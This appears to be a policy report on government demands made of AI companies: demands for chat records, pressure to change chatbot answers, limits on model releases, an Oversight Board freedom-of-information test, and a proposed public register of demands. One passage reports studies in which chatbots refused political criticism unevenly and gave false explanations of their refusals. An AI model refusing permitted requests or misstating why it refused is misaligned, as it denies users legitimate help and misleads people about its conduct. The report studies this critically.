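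### Why chat records reveal more

A government request for a user's content can expose much more at an AI company than at an older online service. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion at the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members include companies, academics and campaigners. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the campaign group CDT, pointed out that AI companies may keep prompts, whole conversations and what their systems have inferred about a user. People also tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine. An AI agent working for a user may have access to their email, workplace messages, browsing history, screenshots and passwords.

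Governments can obtain only what the company has kept and can link to a person. A company's earlier decisions about how long to store conversations and whether to encrypt them therefore determine much of what officials will get. Deleting all conversations would make it harder for companies to personalise their products and investigate misuse.

Police can also start with a prompt and try to identify the person who typed it. In a recent US child safety case, a suspect had shared ChatGPT prompts in an anonymous chat with an undercover FBI officer, and the government asked OpenAI to identify the user who had entered them. GNI's policy lead, Shreya Tewari, discussed this as an example of a "reverse search", and Abdalla describes the request as appropriately scoped. The same method could identify everyone who had asked a chatbot how to organise a protest.

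Google leaves accounts out of its total when a request does not specifically identify them but reaches them through other criteria. If an AI company counted the same way, a search through thousands of people's prompts could add one request to its report and no accounts.

### Requests to change what a model says

Google also counts government requests to remove content, including requests to check whether something breaks Google's own rules. The Metropolitan Police used the same kind of request to get drill music removed from Instagram. By contrast, Google's *EU DSA Report*, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires, counts only formal orders and refers readers to the voluntary reports for everything else.

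OpenAI has published its rules for government requests to remove content, but the rules don't include a count of those requests. Officials must write from a government email address, explain the legal basis and identify the content. OpenAI then weighs its own terms, the legal basis and the effect on users' human rights. It normally notifies users before giving their data to a government, unless the law forbids it, but for removal requests it only reserves the right to notify them.

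OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that EU authorities sent no formal orders under the act for ChatGPT in 2025. This figure does not cover informal requests or demands from outside the EU. The act also fits chatbots poorly. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai and notes that the official templates do not always suit such a service.

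All these reports are designed for content that can be removed, such as a video with its own address. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so an official who dislikes what it writes about a president would have to ask the company to change the chatbot's training, standing instructions or filters. The company could make any of these changes without removing an item, and a count of removals would not include them.

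Testing a model does not show whether a government demanded its refusals either. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that ten commercial models, when asked to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders, refused 14 per cent of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict it. The researchers sent their requests from Australia, where no law forbids mocking a foreign ruler, but Gemini 3 Pro still declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy.

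These results are compatible with secret government demands but are not evidence of them. The models may have learned caution from their training text, or developers may have made them cautious about protests in dangerous places. The Board could not tell which, and it warned that models' explanations of their behaviour are unreliable. Some models responded that they had a rule against criticising named leaders and then produced the same flyer about President Trump.

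### The Oversight Board's test of 16 agencies

The Board also used freedom of information (FOI) laws to question 16 public bodies in the UK, Germany, Brazil, South Africa and India (Asare-Kyei, 2026, *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*). Asare-Kyei is a member of the Board, and Meta had no part in this research. The Board first looked for countries that often send demands to social media companies, because they might also be contacting AI companies. It then narrowed the list to countries with workable FOI procedures, while keeping a spread of regions.

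The Board asked whether each agency had contacted AI companies to do any of four things:

- obtain users' prompts, or aggregate data about them
- obtain the answers that models gave
- make a model produce, or not produce, specific information
- make a model promote, or not promote, particular opinions or factual claims

It also asked for the legal basis or policy behind any requests, and for data and examples. No agency provided the information.

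| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| No information or no relevant policy | Brazil: the Supreme Federal Court, Federal Police, data protection agency, justice ministry, presidential communications office and federal prosecutors. Germany: the Federal Network Agency. India: the ministries of electronics and IT, home affairs, and information and broadcasting. UK: the Home Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator |
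| Too costly to answer | UK: the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which did not reply again after the Board narrowed its request |
| No policy, and would neither confirm nor deny the rest | UK: the Metropolitan Police, citing national security, investigations and the prevention of crime |
| Commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property | India: the Election Commission, which refused again on appeal |
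| No formal response | South Africa: the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies |

The most common answer, "no information", is ambiguous. It sounds like a statement that the agency has never approached an AI company, but freedom of information laws generally cover records, not events. *Determining whether we hold information*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes the British definition of information as "information recorded in any form". If an official phoned a company and nobody took notes, the agency can truthfully reply that it holds nothing. The ICO's *Request handling, Freedom of Information* says an agency may also reach that conclusion on the balance of probabilities after a proper search finds nothing, so a record may still exist somewhere that nobody looked.

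Having no policy is weaker evidence still, since the Metropolitan Police had none for its hundreds of requests about drill music.

Ofcom may hold relevant information despite its answer of "no information" in the table. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) is a reply of 1 April to an unnamed person who had asked almost the same questions as the Board. In it, Ofcom wrote that it had met several companies that might count as generative AI companies. It did not deny holding relevant emails, meeting notes and formal information requests, but said that finding them would take more than the legal limit of 18 hours of staff time. If the Board sent that request, the answer in the table may be Ofcom's reply to a later, narrower one, and "no information" would then apply only to that narrower question.

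The Metropolitan Police's reply is not evidence either way. The ICO's *Part two* explains that British agencies may refuse to confirm or deny holding information when doing either would reveal something the law protects. The refusal protects this only if an agency uses it whether or not it holds the information.

The test also covered only countries where an outsider has some chance of getting an answer, so it could not include the governments whose critics the models were least likely to help. It left out the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based.

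### Limits on releases and terms of government use

OpenAI chose to disclose that the US government had asked it to limit GPT-5.6, and Anthropic chose to disclose that an order had led it to withdraw Fable 5. Neither the request nor the order appeared in any regular report, and the details have emerged gradually. Reuters saw the letter that lifted the controls on Fable 5, and DW listed its conditions, including that Anthropic would report malicious activity to the government.

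Under that condition, a company gives the state information without a separate request for each case. Anthropic's reports under it may not belong in its table of government requests, so a limit on a release may have created a flow of data that the company's figures do not show. It is unclear from the letter whether the reports would identify users.

The framework for reviewing later models remains unpublished. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), dated 7 August, asked the Commerce Department's export control bureau for the complete text within 20 working days. By September, the campaign group was in court over its requests (Protect Democracy, 2026).

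Officials disclose little about their own use of AI either, apart from the military contract records that The Intercept sued to obtain. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, asked the White House budget office in July for records on making Grok available to federal agencies. The group wrote that, as far as it knew, the office had not released its completed reviews, its decisions on whether Grok complied with federal AI policy, or its procurement approvals. Those records would show which terms the government accepted from xAI and which it insisted on.

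### What the AI laws require

California and New York have passed laws to make frontier AI developers more transparent, and the EU has a broader AI law. All three mainly address the risks of the companies' own products.

| Law | What companies must disclose | Government demands |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | A safety framework and risk summaries for new models, to the public. Serious safety incidents, to the state | Not covered |
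| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | A safety framework, to the public. Serious safety incidents, to the state | Not covered |
| EU AI Act (2024) | A summary of training data, to the public. Technical documents and, for the riskiest models, serious incidents, to regulators | Not covered |
| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | Figures on content moderation | Formal orders from EU authorities only |

Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A company could mention government testers there, but it would not have to disclose that officials had asked it to delay the model, restrict its customers or change its answers. Both laws discussed here also have exclusions that limit disclosure about government and military uses of AI, which are the hardest to see. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government"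 from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The omission is understandable, because legislators were worried about companies hiding dangers from the state. But in 2026 the state began taking part in release decisions, and none of these laws would have required OpenAI to disclose the request about GPT-5.6.

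SB 53 contains a useful model for handling secrets. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. A law requiring disclosure of government demands could apply the same rules to officials.

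### Proposals and objections

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests at every stage of a model's life, including training, pre-release review and later updates. It also wants them to tell users when a law, company policy, formal request or informal pressure has blocked or shaped an answer, and to name the country concerned. In 2024, after the Board recommended it, Meta began telling users when it had removed their posts because of a government request.

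Chatbot refusals are harder to attribute to a government than post removals. When Meta removes a post, a person or system has applied a rule to it, and Meta can look up which one. A model may refuse because of patterns in its training that nobody chose. The developer could honestly attribute a refusal to a government only if it knew the cause, such as a filter it had added at a ministry's request. A notice limited to those cases would still be useful.

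The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override whenever the government restricts an AI model, "regardless of the authority used". But the request about GPT-5.6 used no legal authority, so a law would have to cover requests explicitly, or officials could avoid it by making a request instead of issuing an order. The think tank also says it is easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of its release. It gives no example, but the possibility is a reason to record all the conditions attached to a release in one place.

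GNI is preparing a report on how governments obtain generative AI data through legal processes. The measures its members discussed in November, such as encryption, would reduce the data companies can hand over but would not reveal who had asked for it. After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic proposed a statutory process for blocking unsafe releases. That would identify an office with the power to decide, but the statute would also need to require the office to publish its decisions.

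The agencies that turned down the Oversight Board raised the main objections to disclosure, the most serious of which is security. If a small police force disclosed a single request for chat records, a suspect might realise who it was about. This objection applies much less to national totals, since OpenAI already publishes its own count, and little to publishing a policy. It also does not justify keeping the public from knowing that a ministry wants a chatbot to describe its minister differently.

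Confidentiality protects some of what companies tell officials. A company explaining why it cannot comply might describe how its filters work, which a rival or an attacker could use. But an official's request to a company is the state's own information. India's Election Commission cited trade secrets when it refused an information request that covered its own contacts with companies. Trade secrecy would be a poor reason to withhold an official's request to change what a chatbot tells voters.

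The cost objection depends on when officials do the work. Ofcom counted each hour of searching as £25, so its 18-hour limit came to £450. Searching two years of emails across several teams could easily cost more, but noting a request on the day somebody makes it takes minutes. Ofcom also had a fair complaint about the scope, because the question covered every "communication" with an AI company. A regulator talks to the firms it regulates all the time, and a log of every meeting would make it hard to find the few in which it wanted something changed.

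### What a register entry would need

None of these proposals specifies what a record of a single demand should contain. The design below is an inference from the disputes over surveillance, social media, exports and AI, and nobody has proposed it in this form.

A register would list demands to change a model, limit a release or alter the terms of government use. Requests for an individual's data should stay out of it, because there are hundreds of them and publishing each one could expose the person under investigation. Better counts would suit those, with a separate figure for searches that start from a prompt. Each entry in the register would need five kinds of information:

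- **Who asked.** The office and a named official. OpenAI already insists on a named official for data requests.
- **On what authority.** The law that the official relied on, or the word "none". The phone companies that helped the NSA after 2001 had letters, but for years not the certification that the law specified.
- **Whether refusal was possible.** This means the legal position and also anything officials said would happen if the company declined. Brendan Carr's "the easy way or the hard way" would belong here.
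- **Who decided.** What the company had planned before the demand, what it did afterwards, and who settled the details. Without the earlier plan, nobody can tell whether the demand changed anything, which was the difficulty in *Murthy v. Missouri*.
- **When the entry can be published.** Immediately, unless an official signs for a delay and sets an end date. Officials could renew the delay, but they would have to give a reason each time.

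The government and the company should each file their own account. They will sometimes disagree, as they did about how long Anthropic had to fix Fable 5, and two dated accounts would give a committee something specific to ask about. Filing separately would also make it riskier for either side to leave something out.

A list of government demands would not help if both the company and the government preferred silence. An official who phones a friendly executive does not want to record the request, and the executive may value the friendship too much to report it. Requiring each company to sign a yearly statement that its list is complete, with a penalty for lying, would make such requests harder to hide. The statement would work a little like a warrant canary, except that failing to sign would have legal consequences. It would not catch a hint so vague that the executive could deny having understood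 it as a request.

An entry for GPT-5.6, using only what is public, would have several gaps:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company and product | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 models |
| Office that asked | The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy, according to Axios |
| Official responsible | |
| Date of the request | |
| Text of the request | |
| What it asked for | A limited release before the wide one |
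| Legal authority | None identified. The White House called testing voluntary and said that no permission was required |
| Could OpenAI legally refuse? | Yes |
| What officials said would happen if it refused | |
| What OpenAI had planned | An open launch, according to Sam Altman |
| Who decided to limit the release | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Who had the final say on the partners | |
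| Test for ending the limit | |
| Start and end | 26 June to 9 July 2026 |
| Published by the company | 26 June 2026 |
| Published by the government | |

OpenAI could probably provide most of the missing details by itself, since it received the request and dealt with the officials. The government could too, although it might reasonably keep the test for ending the limit secret if that test described particular hacking skills.
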